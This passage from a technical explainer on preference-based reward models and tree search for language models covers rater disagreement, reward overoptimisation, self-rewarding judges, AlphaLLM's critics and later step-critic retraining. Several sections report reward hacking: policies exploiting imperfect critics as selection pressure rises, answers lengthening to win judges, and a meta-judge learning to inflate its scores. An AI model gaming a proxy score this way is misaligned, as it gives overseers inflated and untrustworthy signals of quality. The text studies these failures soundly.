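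The formula allows for some inconsistency by giving the lower-scoring answer some chance of being chosen. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Both assumptions treat disagreement as noise around one shared opinion.

Now suppose 100 people read two essays on closing the main street. Sixty firmly prefer A, which is short and forceful, and forty firmly prefer B, which is longer and more cautious. The formula fits these choices best when it gives A a probability of 0.6, so

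*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The gap would be the same if all 100 people found the essays almost equally good and leaned slightly towards A. The fitted score therefore looks like a mild preference for A, though nobody in the group has one.

Training can turn this small gap into a large change in behaviour. If a policy starts by writing both kinds of essay equally often, applying the weighting exp(*s*/β) from the first section with β = 1 gives a mix of 60% A and 40% B, the same as the split among readers. With β = 0.1, the mix is 98% A.

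Developers often take a majority vote among raters before training, which makes a 60 to 40 split look the same as a unanimous choice. Zhang and colleagues found that critics produced similar score gaps for pairs that divided people and pairs on which they agreed, even when the critics were trained on every rater's individual choice. An AI judge had the same problem: on one dataset, it picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed and 76.0% of those where they were most strongly divided.

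The scores also ignore how much an answer helps or harms each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose leaving it out gives 1 point of benefit to each of the 80% who don't need the grant and does 10 points of harm to each of the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, a net loss. But 80% of users would still choose the answer without the grant, and the critic would score it higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

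Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. When raters' choices depend on information the critic isn't given, such as the raters' income, the critic ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the probability that raters prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives, and it resembles a voting rule of the same name. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. As a result of this ranking, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in an election.

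### Keeping the disagreement in the score

One response is to model groups of raters separately. If developers know who made each choice, they can train one critic for readers who like forceful essays and another for readers who like cautious ones. Both critics would then show strong preferences, in opposite directions. But the groups are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on training for diverse preferences mostly simulated disagreements, using features and frequencies that the researchers had chosen.

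Ouyang and colleagues ran a limited test with real people using InstructGPT's data. They divided their contractors into five groups and trained critics on four groups at a time. The critics predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose choices they were trained on. The small drop suggests that contractors hired in the same way have similar tastes on average, but it tells us little about people outside that pool.

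Another response is to predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed critics that do this, and Zhang and colleagues trained a version that predicts a mean and a spread. For the two essays, the means might be close and the spreads wide, which would indicate that readers feel strongly but disagree. Zhang and colleagues measured how well critics could identify pairs that strongly divided readers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their single-score critics got between 0.44 and 0.49. The mean-and-spread critics got 0.58 and 0.62, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences, but still missed many of the divided pairs.

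Even a perfect description of the readers wouldn't determine which essay the policy should write. The policy could ask the user, but a judge may give it a lower score for asking. On ambiguous prompts, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification and 8.48 to responses that answered several interpretations.

### Choosing too hard by an imperfect score

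A critic can also fail when raters do not disagree. Gao and colleagues showed this by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter critic, the "gold model", whose judgments they treated as the truth. They trained smaller critics, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices on 100,000 pairs of responses. They then selected responses with a small critic and checked the selections against the gold model.

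One way of selecting was best-of-*n*, the reranking method from the previous section. Gao and colleagues measured how far choosing among *n* responses moves the output from what the policy would normally write, using a distance *d*:

*d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The distance grows slowly. It is about 1.2 for 10 responses, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The improvement in the gold score, *R*, followed a simple curve:

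*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the critic's errors reduce that rate (this β is unrelated to the one in the weighting formula). The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The small critic's own score rises throughout, so developers watching only that score would not know when to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall when their critic reranked solutions in school mathematics.

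Larger critics had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons, below which critics of every size did little better than guessing. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The results fitted the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only 40% as the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000.

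With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve. InstructGPT was trained with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy, partly to prevent such a decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this kind of penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the original policy, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

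The gold model was right by definition, so the experiment leaves out raters' mistakes and disagreements. Preference models trained on human judgments have those problems as well as the ones Gao and colleagues measured.

### Feedback from a model instead of a person

Human comparisons are expensive, and a critic trained once on a fixed set of them doesn't improve along with the policy. By 2022, researchers had begun using language models to provide the feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises responses according to written principles, and its judgements help train a preference model. The preference model then stays fixed while the policy trains on its scores.

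*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used no further training and instead had a model comment on its own answer and then revise it. GPT-4's revised replies in conversation beat the originals in 74.6% of comparisons, but its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT checked its own mathematics, it reported no errors in 94% of cases. Gains exceeded 5 percentage points when an outside source could identify wrong answers, so the models seem to have been better at fixing errors than at finding them.

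*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both policy and judge, so that training could improve it in both roles. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model had written those judgements itself, but the researchers kept only the ones that ranked answers in the same order as people had, so human preferences still shaped the judge at the start.

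The judging prompt asked for a short justification and a score out of five, with one point for each of these:

1. The response is relevant and gives some information.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements usefully.
4. It is clear, well organised and written from an assistant's perspective.
5. It is tailored to the question, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

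The prompt's wording made a large difference. Before training on any judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with an earlier prompt that described five levels of quality to choose from.

The fine-tuned model, M1, was the first of three. It wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times. The researchers averaged the scores and paired the best response with the worst, leaving out ties. They then trained M1 on 3,964 such pairs to make M2, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one without training a separate critic. M2 produced 6,942 pairs in the same way to train M3.

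| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | GSM8K accuracy | Answer length (M1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 60.3% | 1.0 |
| M2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 59.3% | 1.4 |
| M3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 57.7% | 2.3 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compared each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. M3 did better than Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, two prominent models at the time. But the answers also became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They found the same trend, but the judges were the researchers, and length could have influenced them too.

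The judge also improved, although the later rounds added no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because judging partly depends on following instructions, which the model was already getting better at.

Accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly in each DPO round, and on another test the scores for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose less than those for writing and the humanities. Yuan and colleagues think the method mainly helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had, and that their starting prompts contained too little reasoning. The judging prompt may be another reason. None of its five points explicitly depends on whether the answer is correct, so a clear, well-organised explanation of why Lena owes $105 could score highly. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) noted that methods of this kind performed poorly in mathematics, and had the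 model judge individual steps instead.

### Training the judge as well

In July 2024, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gave the model a third role, meta-judge. The method starts with 11 judgements of each response and selects the response whose scores vary most. The meta-judge compares pairs of that response's judgements and decides which one applies the five-point prompt better. DPO then trains the model to write judgements like the winning ones. The meta-judge is the same model, so the method adds no human data.

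The second change dealt with response length. The method chooses the shortest of the responses that score close to the best as the preferred example, and the longest of those that score close to the worst as the rejected one.

The experiment used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length. The model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, while its answers stayed about the same length. Self-Rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about 4 of the 16.5 percentage points gained. Performance in mathematics again improved only slightly.

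The meta-judge also developed biases. In comparisons that had a winner, it at first preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 63.0% of the time, and after one round of training it did so 97.7% of the time. Because training rewarded higher scores and no outside standard corrected them, the judge learned to score more generously. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. The last two rounds trained only the policy. Later attempts to train models on their own rewards in mathematics could collapse altogether. For open-ended writing, many developers replaced the single score with a rubric, a longer list of specific criteria.

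## April 2024: AlphaLLM puts three critics into one search

When Yuan and colleagues made a model its own judge in January 2024, it got slightly worse at mathematics. Three months later, Tian and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab tried another way for a model to learn from its own answers. They doubted that a language model could reliably improve its own work on problems that need complex reasoning, so they turned to AlphaGo, which chose its moves by looking ahead through many possible continuations of the game. Their system, AlphaLLM, looks ahead through many possible continuations of a solution, using three trained critics to identify the promising ones. The policy then trains on the best solutions found.

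### Three obstacles to copying AlphaGo

AlphaGo learned from a large stock of expert games and could produce more games by playing against itself. Good questions with good answers are much scarcer, and self-play has no obvious equivalent for a language model.

A language model also has far more continuations to consider. A Go player can place the first stone on any of 361 points. Llama 2, the open model behind AlphaLLM, picks each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so there are roughly 10^450 possible texts of a hundred tokens. A search that treated every token as a move would mostly explore small differences in wording.

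The remaining obstacle is that feedback on language is often subjective. Tian and colleagues used synthetic questions to address the shortage of data, longer moves to reduce the size of the search, and the three critics to address the lack of clear feedback.

### From a new question to a training example

Each round of AlphaLLM's self-training has five steps:

1. Write new questions by varying existing ones.
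2. Search through partial solutions to each question, using the critics' scores to decide where to look next.
3. Take the finished solution with the highest combined score.
4. Discard it if the ORM scores it below a threshold.
5. Fine-tune the policy on the solutions that remain.

For the first step, the team used a method similar to MetaMath's, a 2023 project that rewrites mathematics questions. Lena's shopping bill, for example, could become a question that gives the $85 she paid and asks for the price of the scarf. The team ran two rounds for GSM8K, with 6,400 new questions in the first and 7,900 in the second. Limited resources allowed only one round for MATH, with 5,900 new questions.

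AlphaLLM needs critics during self-training because the new questions have no known answers. An answer checker could have filtered solutions to the original questions, but the critics had to decide which solutions to the new ones were right.

The ORM contributes to the scores that guide the search and then filters the result. If a wrong solution ranks highest because the ORM overrates it, the same ORM will probably let it through the filter. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes scores that guide a search, which affect only one question, from scores used in training, which change the model's parameters. AlphaLLM uses the same critics for both, so training can carry a mistake that would otherwise have affected one answer into the policy.

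### How the tree grows

AlphaLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that AlphaGo used. The question is the root of the tree, each node is a partial solution, and each branch adds one more step. The search repeats four operations:

- **Selection** follows branches down from the question to a node worth extending.
- **Expansion** has the policy write possible next steps from that node.
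- **Simulation** finishes the solution quickly from a new node, to see where it leads.
- **Backpropagation** passes the new node's score up to every node above it, which updates their averages.

Selection has to balance branches that have done well against branches that the search has hardly tried. The standard rule gives each branch a priority:

priority = *w* + *C* √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

Here *w* is the average score of everything found below the branch, *n* is how many times the search has taken it, *N* is how many times the search has visited the node above, and *C* is a number the developers choose. Suppose the search has passed through Lena's first step, the $100 total, 20 times. It went on to a $90 bill 18 times, with an average score of 2.5, and to the mistaken $110 bill twice, with an average of 1.4. With *C* = 1, the priority is 2.5 + 0.58 = 3.08 for the $90 branch and 1.4 + 1.73 =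 3.13 for the $110 branch. The search therefore visits the $110 branch next, despite its lower average. If that visit scores no better, the branch's priority drops to about 2.8 and the search returns to the $90 branch.

*Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) had already applied this kind of search to language models, both to choose answers and to train the model, with either a token or a sentence as the move. AlphaLLM's moves are "options", a term from reinforcement learning for an action made up of many smaller ones. An option can be any length, and a rule decides where it ends. On GSM8K, each option is a single line, so the idea adds little there. For MATH, the team used WizardMath as the policy. It tended to write many blank lines with little between them, so an option ends at a blank line only if the text before it contains a formula.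 A typical solution is about 5 moves long on GSM8K and 10 on MATH.

Two further changes reduce the computation the search needs. The first, adaptive branching, gives a node more branches when the value function's estimates for the possible next steps differ widely from its estimate for the node itself. After Lena's $100 total, the next step can lead to $90 or $110, so several branches are useful. Once the bill is $90, nearly every way of writing the last step leads to $85, so a few branches are enough. The second change merges steps that mean almost the same thing, such as "ten percent of 100 is 10" and "10% of $100 is $10". Tian and colleagues compared several ways to detect such pairs, from counting the characters that differ to asking a language model, and accuracy on GSM8K was between 86.3% and 87.0% with each.

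For the simulation, a small model with 7 billion parameters writes four quick endings, called fast rollouts, from a new node, and the ORM scores each one. The rollouts help because a critic's estimate usually becomes more accurate as a solution nears its end. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo also combined a learned estimate of each position with fast rollouts. The final position of a Go rollout can be scored by the rules of the game, but AlphaLLM needs another critic to judge the solution at the end of each rollout.

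### Three critics from one answer key

To train the critics, Tian and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each training question and compared the final answers with the known ones. Each of the two subjects had about 7,500 questions, which gives about 375,000 solutions per subject.

| | Value function | PRM | ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The question and a partial solution | A partial solution and the next step | The question and a complete solution |
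| Output | A number | A verdict in words | A verdict in words |
| Training target | How often the policy goes on to the right answer | Whether that rate is above a threshold | Whether the final answer is right |
| Starting weights | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | The policy, 70 billion parameters | The policy, 70 billion parameters |

The team trained the value function by regression, adjusting it to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the target. If it predicts 0.6 for a partial solution whose true success rate is 0.9, the squared error is 0.09. They started from a smaller model for this critic because a larger one gave no improvement.

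The PRM and the ORM are language models that give their verdicts as text. Tian and colleagues designed them this way to make better use of what the 70-billion-parameter model had already learned about mathematics. An added layer that outputs numbers would have had to learn its scale from scratch.

Human step labels would have been ideal for training the PRM, but they cost too much. The researchers instead used rollout labels in the style of *Math-Shepherd*, taken from the value function's training data. They label a step as good if its success rate is above a threshold, and they acknowledge that this target matches the value function's. In effect, AlphaLLM's PRM is a second value function with a larger model and coarser labels. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that succeeds 51% of the time gets the same label as one that succeeds 99% of the time.

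On MATH, the ORM could run Python code, including the algebra package SymPy, while assessing a solution. If a solution states that 17 × 23 is 381, a language model may miss the error, but a one-line program returns 391. The program checks the calculation itself, so it needs no answer key. The team left the tools out for GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easier.

All three critics therefore learned from the same comparison of final answers. Their agreement that a step is good is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had each checked the reasoning. None of the critics was trained on labels that would mark Lena's false rule, "ten percent off means ten dollars off, whatever the bill", as a mistake.

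### Scoring one node

The score of a partial solution *s* is a weighted sum:

score(*s*) = β₁ · value(*s*) + β₂ · PRM(*s*) + β₃ · (average ORM score of the fast rollouts from *s*)

Tian and colleagues set all three weights to 1. If each critic's output runs from 0 to 1, the total runs from 0 to 3.

Here is the sum for three ways to continue from Lena's $100 total, with invented numbers. The PRM's number is the probability it assigns to a favourable verdict.

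| Next step | Value function | PRM | ORM average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percent of 100 is 10, so the bill is now 90 dollars. | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| Ten percent off means ten dollars off, whatever the bill, so the bill is now 90 dollars. | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 2.53 |
| Ten percent of 100 is 10, so the bill is now 110 dollars. | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.40 |

In the first row, the value function estimates an 85% chance that the policy will finish correctly, and the PRM gives the step a 95% probability of being good. The small model then writes four endings. Three of them reach $85, and the ORM scores them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The fourth adds the voucher instead of subtracting it and gets 0.2. The four scores average 0.70, and adding this to 0.85 and 0.95 gives the step a score of 2.50. Backpropagation then includes that score in the average for the $100 total, which is 2.14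 once the search has visited each of the three steps once.

The search will mostly avoid the $110 bill, as it should. But nothing steers it toward the sound rule over the false one, and in this example it slightly favors the false one.

### Should the critics count equally?

Tian and colleagues found that the value function had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.79, while the PRM had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.90. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a critic's confidence and how often it is right. This was 0.032 for the value function, or about 3 percentage points, and 0.375 for the PRM, or 37.5 percentage points.

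By these figures, if 50 of 100 partial solutions were good, the value function would accept about 48, including 9 of the 50 bad ones. The PRM would accept about 73, including 28 of the bad ones.

The labels may explain part of the difference. If a step succeeds 60% of the time and the threshold is below 60%, the step is labeled "good". A PRM that learns this label well will give the step a probability near 1, even though it fails four times in ten. If the researchers measured calibration against final answers, the error should be large.

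AlphaLLM justifies adding the scores on the grounds that the critics make different mistakes. The value function misses about a fifth of the good partial solutions and the PRM only a tenth, so the PRM's score can raise the total for some that the value function underrates. This supports using both critics, but not weighting them equally. A sum counts 0.9 from the PRM as much as 0.9 from the value function, although the PRM's score is much weaker evidence that a partial solution is good.

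The PRM's calibration error may do less damage than its size suggests. The search compares branches with one another, so a PRM that gives 0.9 to nearly everything barely changes their ranking. Its score matters when it rejects a step. In the example with 50 good partial solutions, about 82% of the PRM's rejections would be right, compared with 80% of the value function's. A low PRM score should therefore count about as much as a low value estimate, and a high one should count less. A plain weighted sum can't make that distinction. A search could instead drop the steps that the PRM rejects and rank the rest by the value function, or first rescale the PRM's scores to match how often it is right. The published tests add each critic at full weight, so they don't show whether either change would have worked better.

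### What the search found and what the policy kept

Tian and colleagues report that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 57.8% to 92.0%, while accuracy on MATH started at 20.7% and reached 51.0%. Both gains combine the effects of self-training, which alters the policy, and tree search at test time, which alters only how the system arrives at an answer. The paper's results make it possible to separate the two. In the table, "single answer" means that the policy writes one solution by greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token each time.

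| | GSM8K, single answer | GSM8K, with search | MATH, single answer | MATH, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 57.8% | 88.9% | 20.7% | 48.7% |
| After self-training | 73.7% | 92.0% | 23.6% | 51.0% |

Search alone added 31.1 percentage points on GSM8K and 28.0 on MATH. Wei and colleagues report gains of 10 to 40% over greedy decoding for this kind of search in mathematics and programming, so AlphaLLM's gains are not unusual. After training on the solutions search had found, the policy kept 15.9 points of the gain on GSM8K and only 2.9 on MATH when it answered without search.

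Llama 2 had not been fine-tuned for mathematics and might have improved on GSM8K with almost any set of worked solutions, so the self-training result needs another comparison. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 7,500 human-written solutions, it reached 69.3%. Self-training did 4.4 points better without any such solutions, which is a real achievement, although it also used nearly twice as many questions. On MATH, the starting model was WizardMath, which had already learned from 96,000 annotated examples. It may have had fewer easy gains left, and it went through only one round of self-training instead of two.

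Tian and colleagues see the gap between the two ways of answering as a sign that their method has not reached its potential. They suggest that the loop used too little data or that the base model could not learn quickly enough. Their use of the search probably contributed too, because they kept at most one solution from each tree and had the policy imitate it. Two rounds on GSM8K therefore produced no more than 14,300 training examples. They left DPO and PPO, which could also have used the bad branches, to future work.

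Some gap is normal even when training goes very well. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. With search, the program rated 5,185. Its network alone, playing the most probable move without looking ahead, rated 3,055 and would have almost no chance against the full program. The network had still learned a great deal, since its rating was within 100 points of the full version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. It had trained on 29 million games, each with a definite winner, and on the probabilities the search assigned to all the available moves.

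The comparison with GPT-4 also depends on whether AlphaLLM uses search. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K and 42.5% on MATH, and Tian and colleagues describe AlphaLLM's performance as comparable. But GPT-4 wrote one solution to each question, while AlphaLLM searched through hundreds of nodes with several critics and, on MATH, with Python. When AlphaLLM's trained policy answered in one attempt, as GPT-4 did, it scored 18 points lower than GPT-4 on GSM8K and 19 points lower on MATH. When GPT-4 could also write programs, its scores rose to 94.2% and 51.8%.

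### Which parts of the search helped

The team also built up the search one part at a time on GSM8K, before any self-training:

| Parts in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Value function, with the same number of branches at every node | 79.5% |
| Adaptive branching added | 84.9% |
| PRM added | 85.9% |
| Fast rollouts scored by the ORM added | 86.5% |
| Merging of similar steps added | 87.0% |
| Larger search | 88.9% |

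Adaptive branching produced more than half of the 9.4-point gain, and searching longer added another 1.9 points. The second and third critics added 1.6 points, 1.0 from the PRM and 0.6 from the ORM, although Tian and colleagues call the ORM's contribution the more significant.

None of the small steps means much by itself, because GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems and a score near 86% can easily be off by a percentage point through chance. The researchers gave no error bars because repeating the experiments would have taken too much computing power, as training the 70-billion-parameter models took 64 high-end graphics processors.

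The ORM added little here, even with more fast rollouts. With one rollout per node, accuracy was 85.9%, the same as without the ORM. It rose to 86.5% with four and 86.7% with eight.

The ORM joined a search that already had a value function and a PRM trained on the same final answers. These already supplied most of what it could contribute, so the result doesn't show that the ORM was a poor critic. If the critics had been added in a different order, the gain might have come from the ORM, and the PRM might have looked unnecessary. The table also has no search without the value function, so it doesn't show how much that critic contributed.

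On MATH the ORM mattered more, as long as it could use Python tools. The search scored 45.4% with both the tools and options. Using ordinary sentences as moves instead of options lowered the score to 44.1% and raised the number of nodes needed per problem from 148 to 198. Removing the tools as well lowered the score to 38.8%, so the tools added about 5 points, the largest effect of any single part on MATH. Running calculations gave the ORM evidence that did not come from its training labels, which the other two critics lacked.

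### Searching or choosing among fifty solutions

Reranking finished solutions, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a simpler way to use a critic than tree search. Tian and colleagues compared the two methods, measuring effort by the number of nodes. A five-step solution written from start to finish counts as five nodes.

| Method | GSM8K nodes | GSM8K accuracy | MATH nodes | MATH accuracy |
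|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 50 solutions | 229 | 75.4% | 499 | 28.8% |
| ORM chooses from 50 solutions | 229 | 87.7% | 499 | 42.0% |
| Smaller tree search | 55 | 87.0% | 223 | 45.4% |
| Larger tree search | 230 | 88.9% | 341 | 48.7% |

The ORM alone beat majority vote by 12.3 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on MATH when both chose from the same number of solutions. Most of the improvement over a single answer therefore did not require tree search.

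With the same number of nodes on GSM8K, the search scored only 1.2 points higher than reranking. On MATH it scored 6.7 points higher with about two thirds of the nodes. A larger gain makes sense on longer problems. If each of ten steps has a good chance of going wrong, reranking has few correct solutions to choose from, while a search can abandon a bad start early and try another.

However, counting only nodes understates the search's compute because it leaves out the fast rollouts. Four rollouts for each of 55 nodes add 220 completions, which the ORM has to score. The model that writes them is ten times smaller than the policy, but the ORM is not. Reranking 50 solutions requires only 50 ORM scores.

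Later work found less benefit from search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, with the PRM made for it, on 23 sets of problems. Choosing the best of eight complete solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2%, and the best other search method averaged 71.9%. Neither differed significantly from best-of-eight, but both generated considerably more text.

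Cinquin and colleagues trace this to the critic. The correlation between its scores and the solution's correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A search has to use the early scores to decide which partial solutions to extend, while reranking can use the late ones. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the policy often produced a correct answer that the critic did not pick.

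The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. On GSM8K, AlphaLLM's margin over reranking was also too small to be conclusive. On MATH, AlphaLLM used a much weaker policy than Cinquin and colleagues did, which left more room for improvement, and its critics were trained on that policy's solutions. Its fast rollouts also addressed the weakness that Cinquin and colleagues later measured, because they let the ORM score finished solutions even early in the search. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one policy with one critic, so their result doesn't rule out gains in a system built like AlphaLLM.

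### Help from outside the loop

Tian and colleagues describe the improvement in their abstract as achieved "without additional annotations". Like the similar phrase in *Math-Shepherd*'s subtitle, this leaves out the answer key. They state in their results that the critics needed about 7,500 known answers in each subject. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), which appeared a month later, was more explicit about the same requirement. Its tree search produced solutions and step labels using only questions and final answers, and the method trained a single value model instead of AlphaLLM's three critics.

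AlphaLLM also had help from the model that wrote the fast rollouts, Abel-7B-002, which Chern, Zou and colleagues (2023) had fine-tuned for mathematics. Although it was a tenth the size of AlphaLLM's policies, it scored 80.4% on GSM8K and 29.5% on MATH, higher than either policy scored with a single answer, even after self-training. Part of each node's score therefore depended on how well a stronger model could finish the solution, so the method was not self-improvement in the strict sense.

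Tian and colleagues checked how much this mattered by having Llama 2 70B write the fast rollouts instead. Accuracy on GSM8K was 87.3%, compared with 87.0% with Abel. Abel's largest lead over the untrained policy, about 23 points, was on GSM8K, so an advantage from its knowledge should have been visible there. The main reason to use Abel seems to have been speed. But they tested only the accuracy of the search, not whether the policy would have learned as much from solutions found without Abel.

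AlphaLLM's critics were trained on solutions from the original policy and were not updated as the policy changed. In *Math-Shepherd*, one round of training made a fixed critic worse than majority vote. AlphaLLM still improved in its second round on GSM8K, but two rounds are too few to show when the gains would stop. Tian and colleagues listed the fixed critics as a limitation and planned to update them along with the policy, as several later systems did.

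### The obstacle that mathematics avoids

AlphaLLM at least partly overcame two of its three obstacles by generating new questions and making the search small enough to run. Tian and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their experiments provide no evidence about the third obstacle, subjective feedback. They chose mathematics because its answers are clearly right or wrong. They describe the framework as applicable to a wide range of tasks and name other subjects as future work.

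Some of the system would carry over to the essay on closing the main street in Lena's town. The policy could write new essay topics, an option could be a paragraph, and a small model could quickly finish four essays from any opening. The critics would be harder to adapt, because all three learned from known final answers and an essay has none.

A preference model could replace the ORM, and the other two critics could learn to predict its scores. The search would then look for the essay that the preference model rates highest. Gao and colleagues had shown that selecting harder and harder for such a score eventually lowers real quality. A tree search selects at every paragraph as well as at the end, so quality could start to fall sooner.

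Two years later, Wei and colleagues still found tree search most effective where a program can check the final result or a critic can very accurately tell good solutions from bad ones. They give mathematics and programming as the usual examples. For tasks that a system can check only in part, such as answering questions from retrieved documents, they describe combined step and outcome critics as fragile when the scores are noisy.

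## 2024 to 2025: retrain the step critics, or reward checked answers alone

AlphaLLM's three critics stayed fixed while its policy changed during self-training. Between June 2024 and January 2025, some researchers began retraining the critic along with the policy, so that it kept up with the solutions it scored. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead dropped learned critics for mathematics and rewarded its policy only for final answers that a program could check.

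### Updating the critic after every search

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, retrained both the policy and the value model between rounds of search. Their system runs a tree search guided by the value model, much as AlphaLLM does, but only on questions with known answers. The policy then trains on the solutions that reached the right answer, and the value model trains on scores for partial solutions, calculated from the search tree.

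The scores rise as a solution gets closer to the answer. Let *v*_k be the score after step *k*, starting from *v*_0 = 0, and let *m*_k be the smallest number of further steps that the tree needed to reach the right answer. Then

*v*_k = *v*_(k−1) ± (1 − *v*_(k−1)) / (*m*_k + 1)

The sign is positive if the step led to the right answer anywhere in the tree and negative if it never did. A score below zero becomes zero.

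Lena's shopping bill of $100, with 10 percent off and then a $5 voucher, takes three steps. A good solution scores 1/3 after the first step, 2/3 after the second and 1 at the end. If the second step gives $110 and no continuation reaches $85, *m* stays at 2 and the score drops from 1/3 to 1/9. An ordinary value function might give 0.9 after every good step, which wouldn't distinguish a good start from a nearly finished solution. But these scores share a weakness with hard rollout labels, because one successful branch is enough to give a step a plus sign. A second step that used the false rule that ten percent off always means ten dollars off would still score 2/3.

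Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds with three small models and tested each model without search. Accuracy on the MATH competition problems was:

| Model | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 20.8% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 29.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% |
| SciGLM, 6 billion | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.9% |

Only Llama 3 improved steadily. Putting a few worked examples in its prompt, without any training, raised its accuracy to 30.0%, so much of its first gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer. The researchers emphasise an average over MATH and two other tests, which rose in both rounds for all three models. Most of Mistral's rise came from a set of Chinese exam questions, where its accuracy went from 9.9% to 26.3%.

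The comparison with ReST-EM, a simpler method that trains the policy on its own solutions filtered only by their final answers, is more convincing. After two rounds, Zhang and colleagues' method scored between 2.2 and 2.6 points higher on the three-test average. Search on MATH also improved with the updated models. After the first round it did not consistently beat a majority vote that used the same amount of text, but after further rounds it reached 48.5%, against 42.5% for the vote.

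Four months later, a group that included AlphaLLM's developers addressed a different weakness, that AlphaLLM had trained on at most one solution from each tree. *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaLLM-CPL, which also learns from the branches that the search scored poorly. It pairs steps, such as the $90 and $110 bills, that continue the same partial solution and whose scores differ by more than a set margin. DPO then makes the better step more likely relative to the worse one. The system does the same with pairs of complete solutions.

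The order of the training pairs matters too. AlphaLLM-CPL ranks each pair by the gap between its two reward-model scores plus the gap between its two probabilities under the policy, and it recalculates the probability gap after each pass through the data. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 14.6% to 36.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 38.5% to 57.3% for Mistral. On a subset of MATH, Llama 3 went from 28.2% to 33.1%. These gains include an initial round of fine-tuning on the best solutions, as in the original AlphaLLM. The critic stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment shows that AlphaLLM's policy hadn't learned all the useful information in its trees, but it doesn't test retraining the critic.

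### Four rounds of rStar-Math

The fullest test of retraining came from Microsoft in January 2025. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy and a critic of the same size on 747,000 problems with known answers. Each round worked like this:

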